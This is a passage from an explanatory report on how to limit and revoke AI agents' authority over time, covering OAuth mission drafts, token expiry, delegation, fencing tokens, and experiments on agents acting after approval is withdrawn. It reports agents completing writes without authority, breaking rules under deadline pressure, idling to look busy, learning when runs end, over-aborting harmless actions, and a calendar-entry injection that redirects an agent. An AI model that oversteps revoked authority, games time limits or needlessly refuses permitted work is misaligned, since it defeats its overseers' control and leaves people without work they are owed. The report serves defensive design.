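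For open-ended tasks, McGuinness suggests approving conditions instead of a list of items. The manager could let the agent work on any of one customer's invoices below a set amount, including invoices that nobody knew about in October. The agent still couldn't use a service that nobody listed, because every permission must name a service from the original request. How serious this is depends on how often agents run into their limits, which only trials with real work can show.

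An agent can misuse its access even under a well-written mission. If a malicious calendar entry tricks the agent into posting false corrections of $400 each, every request stays within the agent's permissions and the mission remains active. The July draft recommends a separate check on each action for agents whose actions have serious consequences.

### A separate authority service

McGuinness's alternative keeps the mission but moves it out of OAuth. A dedicated server, which he calls a Mission Authority Server, would handle approvals and hold the records but issue no tokens. Authorization servers would use it to check that a mission is active before issuing a token. AAuth's person servers could use it too, so a task that uses both protocols would need only one mission. A job scheduler that never handles tokens could run the same check. The new server would also have a state for missions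 awaiting approval.

This would let the people who understand the business run the approvals, while the login team went on issuing tokens. It would also give the company another server to protect and keep running. If authorization servers saved recent answers to avoid sending a query every time, they might act on old information. If answers were saved for one minute and tokens lasted five, an agent could keep its access for up to six minutes after a revocation.

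A separate server still concentrates power, because an attacker who took it over could mark any mission as active, and every authorization server that trusted it would accept that status. McGuinness thinks a company needs a separate server only if several systems have to share the same missions. The company with the invoice agent has one authorization server and one accounting system, so it would do better to keep the record where it issues the tokens.

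## How does the end of a mission reach tokens, sub-agents and unfinished actions?

On 3 November the finance manager finds the duplicate supplier records, and at 10:00 she revokes the invoice mission. The authorization server stops issuing tokens for it, but the token the agent collected at 09:59 works until 10:04.

In McGuinness's design, an access token is a signed file that lists the permissions, the mission's identifier and the expiry time, so the accounting system can check it using only the signature and its own clock. The system can keep working when the authorization server is down, but it will also accept a revoked token until the token expires.

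When a mission reaches its end date, the agent loses access at that moment, because no token may expire later than its mission. The authorization server already has the end date when it signs each token, so it can shorten the last few. A token issued at 23:58 on 31 December, for example, lasts 119 seconds instead of 300. The server can't shorten tokens in this way for a revocation that nobody has made yet.

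### Asking about the mission

OAuth has a standard query, called token introspection, that lets a service check with the authorization server whether a token is still valid. McGuinness makes this optional for missions. If a company uses it, the server must report a token as inactive once its mission has ended, even if the token has not expired and nobody has canceled it. The reply also gives the reason, "revoked" or "expired".

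The introspection standard advises against giving details about inactive tokens. McGuinness departs from it so that a service can tell whether the mission has ended or the token is just invalid. An agent should replace an expired token but stop if its mission has been revoked. To limit disclosure, the server may give these details only to services entitled to them, such as the one the token is for. A reply that a token is active doesn't prove that the sender owns it. Many tokens work only with a cryptographic key that the agent holds, and the accounting system has to check that key itself.

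Queries close most of the five-minute gap, but they add load and delay. Suppose 10,000 agents each make two requests a second. If services query the server on every request, the server has to answer 20,000 queries a second on top of the token renewals, and each request has to wait for a reply. A service can save each answer for 30 seconds, which cuts the load to about 333 queries a second but lets a revoked agent carry on for up to 30 seconds. It can also query only before writes, since an agent that reads a few more invoices after 10:00 does little harm.

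The delay also depends on where the check runs. McGuinness compares several arrangements in a companion profile on runtime enforcement. A checking service next to the mission record learns of state changes soonest, but it fails when the record's server fails. A checking service built into the accounting system adds the least delay to each request, but it needs steady updates on mission states and may act on an outdated one. He expects frequent checks to reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because a mission can still end after the reply to a check and before the write.

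### Sending a notice

The authorization server could instead tell the accounting system when something changes. API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces, gives an example in which a token is valid for an hour but the company fires its user after forty minutes. OAuth has no message to report this. The Shared Signals Framework, which became a final specification in September 2025, adds a signed notice that one system sends to another about a security event.

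A companion specification from the OpenID Foundation (2025) defines the events, including "session revoked". *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale and Deshpande, 2026) sets out what products from different vendors must have in common to exchange these events, and it was still a draft in February. A "session revoked" event concerns a login session, not a mission, so McGuinness has drafted separate notices for missions. A company can build on a finished standard for sending notices, but the mission notices are only a proposal.

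Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, describe two ways to deliver notices. The sender can push each notice immediately, or the receiver can collect them in batches at intervals. If the receiver collects them every minute, this reintroduces a delay of up to a minute.

A notice can also get lost without the accounting system detecting it, because a broken connection looks the same as a day with no notices. Token expiry covers this case, since the agent's last token still stops working at 10:04 even if the notice about the invoice mission never arrives. Notices can also arrive in the wrong order, which would matter if someone suspended a mission and then resumed it. ArdurAI's *Revocation v0.1*, a specification from a small project, sensibly treats a notice as a prompt for the service to discard its saved answer and query the token's status again, rather than as a change of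 status in itself.

| Method | Longest access after a revocation | Messages for 10,000 agents | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300-second tokens alone | 300 seconds | 33 renewals a second | Agents lose access as their tokens expire |
| Query on every request | About the time of one reply | 20,000 queries a second, plus renewals | The service refuses everyone or stops checking |
| Query, with answers saved for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | About 333 queries a second, plus renewals | The same, once saved answers run out |
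| Pushed notice | The time the notice takes to arrive | One per revocation for each service, plus renewals | Tokens work until they expire |

In a 2014 exchange on the OAuth mailing list, Phil Hunt suggested a service that reports only revocations, then added that short token lifetimes often make it unnecessary (Richer, *Call for Adoption of "OAuth Token Introspection"*, 2014). Short lifetimes are enough for an agent that only reads invoices. If an agent can write 600 journal entries in five minutes, checking its token before each write seems justified. Revocation notices suit a company with many agents and few revocations, as long as its tokens expire soon enough to limit the harm if a notice is lost.

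### Passing authority to sub-agents

The invoice agent may hand part of its work to a sub-agent, another agent that acts under the first one's authority. In the example in McGuinness's July draft, the agent passes invoice reading to a sub-agent called tool-runner-7. The authorization server exchanges the agent's token for a new one that permits reading but not writing, because the manager allowed the agent to delegate only reading. The new token carries the same mission identifier but works only with the sub-agent's own key.

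Every exchange needs an active mission, so the manager's revocation at 10:00 also stops all the sub-agents from getting new tokens, even if she doesn't know they exist. The draft caps a sub-agent's token at the mission's end date, not at the expiry of the agent's own token, so the sub-agent's token may outlast the agent's by a few minutes. This doesn't lengthen the wait after a revocation. If all tokens last 300 seconds, even one issued at 09:59:59 expires before 10:05.

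The approved permissions also limit how many times agents can pass them on. In the example, the permission to read invoices can be passed on twice. This limits the length of the chain but not the number of sub-agents at each level. The mission's 200-token cap applies to the agent and all its sub-agents together. An agent with 20 sub-agents would need 21 tokens every five minutes, so the mission would run out in about 45 minutes.

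Revoking the whole mission is too drastic if only one sub-agent has gone wrong. If a thief steals the key of one of those 20 sub-agents, the company can cancel that sub-agent's credential and leave the other 19 working, because each has its own key. The company also has to stop the sub-agent from getting a replacement credential. McGuinness's runtime profile does not define a standard command for evicting a single sub-agent, which it leaves to future work.

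Tallam's five-plane architecture has a stricter rule on time. Each permission has a finite lifetime, and an agent that passes it on cannot extend that lifetime. A task that needs more time gets it through new delegations, each of which leaves a record.

These lifetimes are durations, so the rule alone doesn't stop a sub-agent from outliving its parent. The table shows three levels of delegation in one day:

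| Who receives authority | Start | Lifetime | End of its own lifetime | When its authority really ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent, from the manager | 09:00 | 8 hours | 17:00 | 17:00 |
| Matching agent, from the invoice agent | 12:00 | 4 hours | 16:00 | 16:00 |
| Document reader, from the matching agent | 15:00 | 2 hours | 17:00 | 16:00 |

Every lifetime is shorter than the one above it, as the rule requires. But the document reader starts late, so its two hours end an hour after the matching agent's authority does. The reader still has to stop at 16:00 because Tallam also requires every delegation in the chain to be unexpired when the agent acts. Its authority therefore ends at the earliest end time in the chain, including its own. Giving each delegation an end time no later than its parent's would have the same effect and be easier for people to read.

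If the invoice agent gives the matching agent another two hours at 15:50, the document reader should still stop at 16:00. The reader's chain contains the older delegation, and each step's signature covers its start time and lifetime, so editing the old step would break its signature. To keep the reader running, the matching agent has to delegate to it again. A company with several layers of agents therefore has to renew from the top down before the first deadline.

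Tallam's chain also records only what each party could do when it delegated. If the manager moves to another department at 13:00 and loses her access to the accounts, the chain still shows the permission she held at 09:00. Unless someone revokes the delegation, the agents below her can keep using it until it expires. This is a good reason to keep lifetimes short even when the chain is sound.

### A paused agent

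The simplest way to enforce a deadline would be to have the agent's software check the clock before each write. But this relies on the same software the deadline is meant to control, which may be buggy or compromised. The check can fail even when the software hasn't been compromised and its clock is right.

Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, explains how a program can act on a lease that has expired. In his example, only the program that holds a file's lease may change the file, but that program can stall, wake up after another has taken over, and change the file anyway. The database HBase used to have this bug. Stalls happen because some programs pause everything while they clear unused memory, occasionally for minutes, and an operating system can freeze a program at any moment.

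Here is the same sequence with two invoice agents and 60-second leases on one supplier's ledger:

1. At 10:00:00, agent A takes the lease and finds an error of $400.
2. At 10:00:50, A checks the clock and has ten seconds left. Before it can send the correction, its machine freezes.
3. At 10:01:00, A's lease ends.
4. At 10:01:05, agent B takes the lease, finds the same error and corrects it.
5. At 10:01:40, A's machine recovers and sends the correction that A had prepared.

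The ledger now contains two corrections of $400. Checking the clock again wouldn't have helped, because the machine could have frozen after that check too. A network delay can have the same effect. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds, long enough for a write to be sent before a lease ended and arrive after it.

Kleppmann's remedy is to give each lease a higher number than the last. Engineers call this number a *fencing token*, although it isn't a credential and grants no access. In his example, the first program's lease has number 33 and the second's has 34. Each program sends its number with every write, and the storage service records the highest number it has processed. If the first program resumes and sends a write with number 33 after the service has processed number 34, the service rejects the write without needing to check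 a clock.

Hazelcast, which makes software for sharing data between servers, includes these numbers in one of its products. They work only if the service that receives the writes compares them. A company can add this check to its own ledger but usually can't add it to a bank's payment system.

Kleppmann recommends fencing where a mistake would corrupt data, but thinks a simpler lock is enough where the mistake would only waste effort. For example, two agents reading the same invoice wastes a little money, but if they both correct it, the accounts will be wrong.

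Access tokens don't solve this problem. In the example, A has lost its turn by 10:01:40, but its 300-second token is still valid and it still has permission to write journal entries. The same thing could happen if the company's software restarts an agent that seems to have crashed while the first copy is still running. Both copies have the same mission, and the fields McGuinness defines for the mission's tokens don't include a rising number. The draft allows extra fields, so a company could add one, but its accounting system would have to check it.

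Fencing alone doesn't block late writes when a mission ends and no other agent takes over, because the storage service refuses number 33 only after it has received 34. If the manager revokes the mission and nobody else works on the ledger, no higher number arrives, and the service will accept a late write from A unless it also checks the token's expiry or the mission's state. The company could prevent this by sending the ledger a higher number as part of each revocation.

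### Whose clock counts

The invoice mission depends on at least two clocks. The authorization server uses its own to stamp an expiry time on each token, and the accounting system uses another to decide whether that time has passed. A 300-second token works for 420 seconds if the accounting system's clock is two minutes slow, and for only 180 seconds if it is two minutes fast. The agent's clock doesn't affect either result, which is another reason to have the service check expiry.

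Any allowance for small differences between clocks, like the one in Kerberos, keeps every token valid even longer. A company that allows one minute can subtract that minute by issuing 240-second tokens and setting the last ones to expire a minute before the mission does.

Clocks can also jump when a computer corrects its time against a reference server or an administrator resets it by hand. Kleppmann shows how this breaks Redlock, a method that gives a program a lock when at least three of five servers grant it. One program gets the lock from servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, the lock expires early there, and a second program gets it from C, D and E. Both programs now hold the lock. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redlock, published a rebuttal. Kleppmann acknowledged that it made some good points but still concluded that nobody should use Redlock where a mistake would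 corrupt data.

A clock error of a minute or two hardly matters at the end of an invoice agent's 77-day mission, but with a 60-second lease, a one-minute jump can put two agents to work on the same ledger at the same time.

### Beyond the reach of expiry

McGuinness says explicitly that revoking a mission doesn't undo completed actions. If the agent posted 40 wrong corrections before 10:00, all 40 are still in the accounts. Someone else can cancel each one with an opposite entry, but the agent can't, because it no longer has permission to write. In Tallam's approach, by contrast, a policy that permits an action under some condition also permits its reversal if the condition stops holding. That is convenient when the agent isn't at fault, but if the manager revoked the mission because she no longer trusts the agent's entries, a person should reverse them.

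Some actions, such as emailing a supplier, cannot be undone. Tallam therefore sorts actions in advance into fully reversible, partly reversible and irreversible, and requires explicit permission for the irreversible ones.

Work in progress is harder to classify. Suppose the agent uploads a file of 600 entries at 10:03 and the accounting system takes 20 minutes to post them. Because the token is valid when the file arrives, posting may continue until 10:23, long after the token has expired, unless the system checks the token again before making each entry permanent.

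Revocation also weakens when a task crosses into another company. A companion draft by McGuinness lets a partner's authorization server accept a mission and issue its own tokens for it. The manager's revocation stops her company from making new grants to the partner, but the tokens the partner has already issued aren't visible to her server. If the partner's accounting system queries its own authorization server, the reply won't include the mission's state, because only the server that holds the mission may report it. The draft covers one such step between companies and leaves longer chains to later work.

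Revocation doesn't reach tools outside OAuth, such as local files and internal programs, unless the software running the agent enforces it. McGuinness's runtime profile would require the component that controls the tool to check the mission before each action with serious consequences. Without such a check, a password for a supplier's website that someone saved in the agent's settings in October will still work in January.

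## Do agents stop when their permission has ended?

Suppose the invoice agent reads the manager's approval at 09:58 and spends five minutes preparing a correction. The manager revokes the mission at 10:00. At 10:03 the agent is ready to send the entry to the accounting system with its last token, which is still valid. The approval was genuine when the agent read it, but the entry will now go into the accounts unless the agent checks again before sending it or the accounting system checks before recording it.

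Santos-Grueiro (2026) ran experiments on both questions in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, a preprint released in July and revised in November. The paper concerns the commit point, the last moment when a system can still withhold a lasting effect.

### One complete justification

Santos-Grueiro wants the service that makes a change to demand a complete justification for it at the commit point, an approach he calls commit-time authorization. The justification can have five parts:

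| Part | What must be true | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is still in force | The mission is active |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The entry hasn't changed since the manager saw it |
| Dependencies | Any work that had to come first has finished | A colleague has checked the supplier's record |
| Binding | The approval covers this exact change | The account and the amount match |
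| Path | This agent may still make the request | The company hasn't canceled the sub-agent's run |

The grant and the binding are compulsory. Each company decides which of the other parts its policy needs.

All the parts of a permission check must belong to the same approval. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. A program that checks each part separately finds that approval 3 is still in force and that a record from approval 4 confirms version 8 is current. It therefore lets the change through, although no approval still in force covers version 8.

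If approval 3 lapses but approval 4 is complete and current, the same rule allows the change to go ahead under approval 4. Santos-Grueiro has shown the mix-up only in cases he constructed and doesn't claim that it has happened in a real product.

Simpler failures have reached real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for faults, all since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, though nothing had changed since it was given, so an earlier expiry date would not have helped. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern a single product, so we can't tell from this collection how common such faults are.

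### Five models and a withdrawn approval

For the main experiment, Santos-Grueiro wrote 18 tasks that each end in a lasting change to a service. The agent's instructions allow the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still hold. Partway through, the service's owner withdraws the approval or alters one of those conditions. Each task ran with two such events, one per run, which makes 36 runs per model in each of three setups. In the first, the agent got no signal. In the second, it received a factual notice along with the result of its preparation. In the third, it got no notice but had a tool for checking the status of its authority. The service didn't check authority in any run, so stopping was up to the agent.

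The table counts the runs in which the agent completed the task without authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 (answered runs only) | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
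| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The "no signal" column makes the models look worse than they are. In 22 of the 36 runs, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change, so any completed task counted as unauthorized. The other 14 are a fairer test of whether agents check again before they act, because the agent could have found out by rereading a record. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without authority in 8 of those 14, Sonnet in 9, Qwen in 11 and Gemma in 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 it answered, so all five models failed this test more often than not.

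The notice made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol, Sonnet and Fable almost always obeyed the rule once notified that their authority had ended. Qwen failed 15 times, but in 12 of those cases it sent the final write in the same step as the preparation, before any notice could arrive. Santos-Grueiro therefore also compared pairs of runs in which the model had behaved identically up to the change and the notice came before any write. Unauthorized completions fell from 14 to 3 in Qwen's 22 pairs, from 32 to 8 in Gemma's 32, and to zero for the other three models.

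A tool for looking up the state of a mission helps only if the agent uses it, and companies shouldn't assume that the agent will. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 runs and completed two tasks without authority. Sonnet had the same tool, but checked in 12 runs and completed 22 tasks without authority.

The samples are small. Santos-Grueiro, the only author, wrote the tasks himself and ran each one once per condition. His 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol without a signal runs from 53% to 82%, and Sonnet's zero after a notice is compatible with a true rate of up to 10%. Fable's results are even less reliable because Anthropic's API refused 107 of its 288 runs in this study, including every run of three tasks, under a category meant for cyber misuse. The answered runs are therefore not a fair sample. The gap between silence and a notice is too wide for these problems to explain, but they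 could change the ranking of the models.

Agents can also stop too readily and fail to do work they are allowed to do. In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro showed each model a flag indicating whether the authority for an action was still valid and asked it to commit or abort. Qwen committed 207 of 215 actions that carried a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol committed 4, and Sonnet and Gemma committed none. But GPT-5.6 Sol aborted all 54 harmless actions, asking for a fresh check that the test didn't allow, while Sonnet aborted 32 and Gemma 29.

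### Full marks without permission

Agent benchmarks usually measure whether the agent completed the task. Santos-Grueiro took three retail tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, in which the agent changes an address, returns an order or cancels one. He added an approval that the account owner could withdraw, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable, Sonnet and Gemma went ahead in all 12 runs. When the agents saw a notice of the withdrawal, they did not make the changes. The official scorer gave those 12 runs full marks because it compares only the final database with the expected result.

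τ-bench has no approvals of this kind, so its scorer was never meant to catch the problem. But a company that chooses an agent by such a score learns nothing about whether it respects the end of its authority. Santos-Grueiro proposes reporting authorization alongside task success.

He found the same pattern in programming. Agents built on OpenHands, an open-source coding system, fixed two old bugs in a software library, tested the fixes and published them. The approval to publish to production disappeared after the agent had read it. When the publishing service checked only whether the code had changed in the meantime, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs, and their code passed the tests every time.

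When the service also checked the approval, it refused all 12 attempts. In 11 cases the agent then published to a staging area, for which it had separate approval, and in one it stopped. The agents had instructions to use staging if they lost production approval, and the instructions included a command for checking approval. None of the three models ran that command before its first attempt to publish. They handled the refusal well, which suggests that enforcing the approval need not prevent agents from completing the rest of the job. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

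### Checking and writing in one step

An agent that always checks its authority can still write too late, so the service that receives the write should decide whether to accept it, as with fencing tokens. Santos-Grueiro wants that service to check the justification and make the change *atomically*, as a single step that nothing can interrupt.

This is easy when one database holds both the approval and the record. The service locks them, checks, writes and unlocks, and a revocation has to come before or after the whole step. It is harder when approvals sit in one system and accounts in another. Santos-Grueiro's solution has four steps:

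1. The agent proposes an exact change.
2. The approval service checks the justification.
3. If the justification is complete, the service issues a permission for that change alone, with a short life and a number that works once.
4. The accounting system uses up the permission in the same transaction that makes the entry.

Santos-Grueiro compared this with four weaker arrangements, using an approval service and a separate ticket service. Each result below was the same in all 15 runs, three with each model:

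| What happens before the write | Approval withdrawn before the check | Approval withdrawn after the check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| The ticket service checks that the ticket hasn't changed | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| The agent's software reads the approval again | Refused | Write goes through |
| A separate step reads the approval again just before the write | Refused | Write goes through |
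| The ticket service uses up a single-use permission | Refused | Refused |

All five arrangements let legitimate writes through. The choice of model made no difference here, because each model had already prepared its action before the approval changed.

LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, has an approval feature that pauses the agent until a person approves a write, then carries out the write without checking whether anything has changed. A more careful model wouldn't solve this, because the model doesn't run between the approval and the write. In the version Santos-Grueiro tested, all 28 writes that people approved based on outdated facts went through. With his check in place, the software refused all 28.

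A single-use permission can remain valid after a revocation, for at most the permission's lifetime plus twice the largest clock error, according to Santos-Grueiro. Short-lived access tokens involve the same compromise, but a single-use permission might last one second and covers only one write. In his comparison of the two services, every revocation came before the approval service had issued a permission. He tested revocation during a permission's lifetime only with simulated clock ticks.

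The check takes little time. Choosing a complete justification added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the median time of a plainer check of the same evidence. The whole sequence took about 47 milliseconds on a desktop computer and 57 across two cloud machines. A company that makes no check today should plan for the whole sequence, which is still short for an agent that writes twice a second.

Writes fail more often when many workers try to change the same record. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded. Its write changed the record's version, so the other 15 workers' permissions no longer matched. On separate records, more than 95% of writes finished even when permissions lasted only a tenth of a second. If 20 sub-agents all correct one supplier's account, most of their attempts will fail and they will need new approvals. The check would rarely block them if each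 worked on a different supplier's account.

No unauthorized write got past the atomic checks, but that result is partly built in, because the service and the scorer apply the same policy. It shows that the software follows its policy but doesn't test whether the policy is right. If a company forgets to list "the quarter is still open" among its premises, the accounting system will accept entries after the auditors have closed the quarter. Santos-Grueiro's machine-checked proofs are limited in the same way, because they assume a complete policy, honest issuers of approvals and no way around the service. He also reports that W. Shu, who has a competing design, found invalid writes at a rate of about 45% in a reimplementation of Santos-Grueiro's design. Santos-Grueiro replies that the reimplementation used a different policy and receiving service.

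### Telling the time

The agent can know its end date from the start, though it can't foresee a revocation. If a company hopes the agent will stop on its own at midnight on 31 December, the agent has to keep track of the date and act on it.

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied assistants whose notes had gone out of date. In one case, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, and the assistant's notes say to fast beforehand. On 5 June, the user asks how to plan the evening. The assistant has a clock tool, and four of the five models used it in over 90% of runs when nobody had told them the date.

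Looking up the date wasn't enough to prevent the error. Those four models also showed their reasoning, and Su and colleagues examined 346 answers in which the model had today's date and the event was over. In 342 of them, the reasoning included the fact that the event was over. In 116, the answer still told the user to get ready for it. When the software supplied the clock reading, the error was more common after a gap of 120 days than after 30.

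The mistake disappeared when the software compared the dates and explicitly told the assistant that the date had passed. Telling an agent "Your authority ended yesterday" is therefore safer than giving it an end date and the current time. Even then, just over half of the answers contained wording associated with a completed event, though nobody had told the assistant whether the user had gone. An agent could similarly report an expired mission as finished.

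The study used invented conversations in Chinese and tested advice rather than actions. The mistake may also be limited to particular models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made it in 58 of 87 answers, but the later V4.1-Flash made it in none of 84.

An agent also has to judge when to recheck something it read earlier. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with conversations in which a user returns after a gap and asks a question. A stock price needs a fresh check after a few minutes, but the radius of the Earth doesn't. The study kept about 3,000 cases on which people clearly agreed and measured how often models made the same choice. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65% on a scale where guessing gives 50%. Rewording the instructions did little for most models, but extra training showed promise. The study used models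 from 2025 and didn't test whether they rechecked approvals. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model in Santos-Grueiro's study that regularly checked its status, so such checking doesn't seem to have become common since.

Agents also vary in how well they keep to a set working time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for the full time requested, which ranged from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%. Given 16 times as long for the same task, Astra worked about 12 times as long and Fable about twice as long. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested.

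Astra ran more than 5% over in 34% of its runs, usually by a small margin. The instruction asked the agents to use the whole period and didn't forbid going past it, so these overruns broke no rule. But a company that relied on Astra to end its own access would often see short overruns. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs with readable records, the agent appeared to finish its work and then told the computer to wait until the time was up, so ending on time doesn't show that an agent worked for the whole period.

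Agents estimated the length of a finished run well when they could see timestamps and the durations of their tool calls. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed those clues, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical error grew from a factor of 1.07 to 5.4, and the errors of Astra and Fable reached a factor of about 2.6. An agent whose logs carry no times, or the wrong ones, has little other evidence of how long it has been running.

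The agents' forecasts of how long they need matter because, in McGuinness's design, the agent's software proposes the end date. All three agents usually overestimated, GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of about three and the others by factors of 1.3 to 1.4. An agent that proposes its own deadline will therefore tend to ask for authority that lasts longer than the work. The manager should compare the request with how long similar jobs have taken.

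A better sense of time also has a drawback, because an agent that can keep to a deadline can plan around it too. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite an investigation into agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. These were apparently internal OpenAI runs.

### When time runs short

Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, tested whether AI agents negotiating a job offer concede more as a deadline approaches, as people do. Each pair of agents had four to six minutes and no way to check the time themselves. When the agents were told the time limit only at the start, two copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations. When they were shown the remaining seconds at every turn, they reached a deal in 97 of 300.

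The agents were able to negotiate well, closing at least 98% of deals when the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes. When they could see a countdown, their offers hardly changed, but they accepted far more of them.

The wording of the reminder mattered as much as the information in it. A message to act with urgency that didn't give the time left worked better than the countdown. Telling the model to keep track of time itself raised GPT-5.1-chat-latest's rate from about 2% to 36% but slightly lowered GPT-5-mini's. Only five of the ten model configurations showed a statistically clear benefit from the countdown, and some rarely reached a deal under any condition. Sehgal and colleagues conclude that designers can't assume that models are aware of deadlines.

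Pressure can also make an agent less careful. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a safe tool and a harmful one that would achieve the same result, and warned them not to use the harmful one. The safe tool kept returning errors. Each of six kinds of added pressure, including lack of time, made models more likely to pick the forbidden tool. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 79% of cases, the highest rate among the models tested. The tools were simulated, the models are from 2025, and a safe route that never works is an extreme case, but the results still suggest a risk when an agent has 40 invoices left at 23:50 on the last day. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) also lists upcoming deadlines and tight budgets as pressures that can lead a well-meaning agent to put its task before its safety rules.

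A limit can change an agent's behavior even when the agent is far from reaching it. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tracked its use of its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. The model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to estimate that the window was nearly full, sometimes with plenty of room left. This is one developer's observation of one model, and it concerns text length rather than time, but an agent that misjudges how long its authority will last might rush in the same way.

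A countdown in the agent's instructions may therefore help it finish on time but also lead it to take shortcuts. A plain statement that its authority has ended is less likely to do so, because the agent then has no reason to hurry, unless it has preferences about what happens afterwards. Some researchers hope to train agents not to have such preferences. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in 2026 in which agents acted outside their permitted scope, which is a further reason to enforce limits outside the model. The accounting system should refuse the 10:03 entry whether or not the agent has registered that the manager changed her mind.

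## When should authority be renewed, and what should the renewal check?

Suppose that on 31 December the invoice agent still has 40 invoices to match, and the manager wants to give it two more weeks. In McGuinness's design nobody can change a mission's end date, so the manager has to approve a new mission. The company could automate this by having software approve an identical mission each time one expires, but the agent would then keep its access for as long as its program kept running.

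Automatic renewal shows only that the agent is still running. Revalidation is a fresh check that the reasons for granting the authority still hold. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* gives the example of a system that refreshes a token at 3 a.m. The refresh doesn't re-authorize a mission that someone set up at 9 a.m. The foundation is an industry group that works on identity standards, and the document is still an editor's draft.

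### What the manager has to check

Before she approves two more weeks, the manager needs answers to several questions:

| What may have changed | Questions about the invoice mission | Who or what can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Are any third-quarter invoices still unmatched? Does the company still want them matched? | The accounting system for the count, the manager for the rest |
| Facts | Is the quarter still open? Are the supplier records sound? | The auditors and the accounts team |
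| Risk | Has anyone changed the model or its tools? How many of its entries did people have to reverse? | The IT staff and the accounting log |
| Scope | Does the agent still need to write entries, or only to read? | The access logs and the manager |
| Approver | Does she still run this department? Could she grant this access today? | Staff records |

Software can collect many of these answers before she sees the request. If no unmatched invoices remain, the mission can end without her input.

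Some changes require a new approval before the old one expires. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, the behavioral scientist Tsipursky imagines an employee who scans her face to approve an agent's purchase of machinery. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a different shipping address. The face scan proves that the right person was present, but she agreed to a different order. The change would also fall within a five-minute limit on the approval, so the limit wouldn't help. Tsipursky wants an approval to lapse at a set time or when an important term changes, whichever comes first. He also wants the approval screen to show the exact change, the money at stake and a visible way to refuse or ask a question. A renewal screen should also show what has changed since the last approval, or the person approving will see the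 same page each time.

### Fixed review dates

The simplest design schedules reviews at regular intervals. The manager could split the 77 days into eleven one-week missions and approve each in turn. If she doesn't respond, the agent loses its access at the end of the week. Some companies may prefer to send a reminder and leave the mission running until she responds, but then forgetting a review has the same effect as approving the mission.

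Reviews on a fixed schedule are not timed to events. With a weekly review, a change that happens at a random moment goes unreviewed for three and a half days on average, and for up to seven. In most weeks nothing will have changed, so the manager spends the review confirming what she already knew.

### Current rules for every run

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a framework intended partly for agents that run on a schedule with nobody present. The owner signs a *standing delegation*, which identifies the agent and sets its widest permissions, its schedule and a hard expiry date. The agent can't use the standing delegation directly to do work. At the start of each run, AgentBound fetches the owner's current rules, which the paper calls a constitution, and then uses the standing delegation to create a short-lived *task delegation*.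 The task delegation contains a hash of those rules, and its permissions can be no wider than those in the standing delegation.

Suppose the invoice agent runs every night under this design. When the manager finds the duplicate supplier records on 3 November, she adds a rule that a person must review any entry for those suppliers. That night's run applies the rule without a new approval. She can't use the rules to widen the agent's access, because AgentBound applies the strictest of three judgments, based on the delegation, the owner's rules and the receiving service's description of the action. Each decision also produces a signed receipt that records the version of the rules, so an auditor can later repeat the decision and compare the results.

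AgentBound keeps the rules up to date, but it doesn't check whether the work still has a purpose. If the manager forgets about the agent, every run will fetch the rules she last wrote until the standing delegation expires. If she changes a rule during a run, the change takes effect in the next run. Kaul and colleagues have specified a benchmark for AgentBound but have not yet reported results.

### Authority that follows the evidence

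A company also needs to know whether the agent is still fit for the job. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes authority depend on current evidence about this. The approver sets a ceiling. Below it, software works out what the agent may do at the moment:

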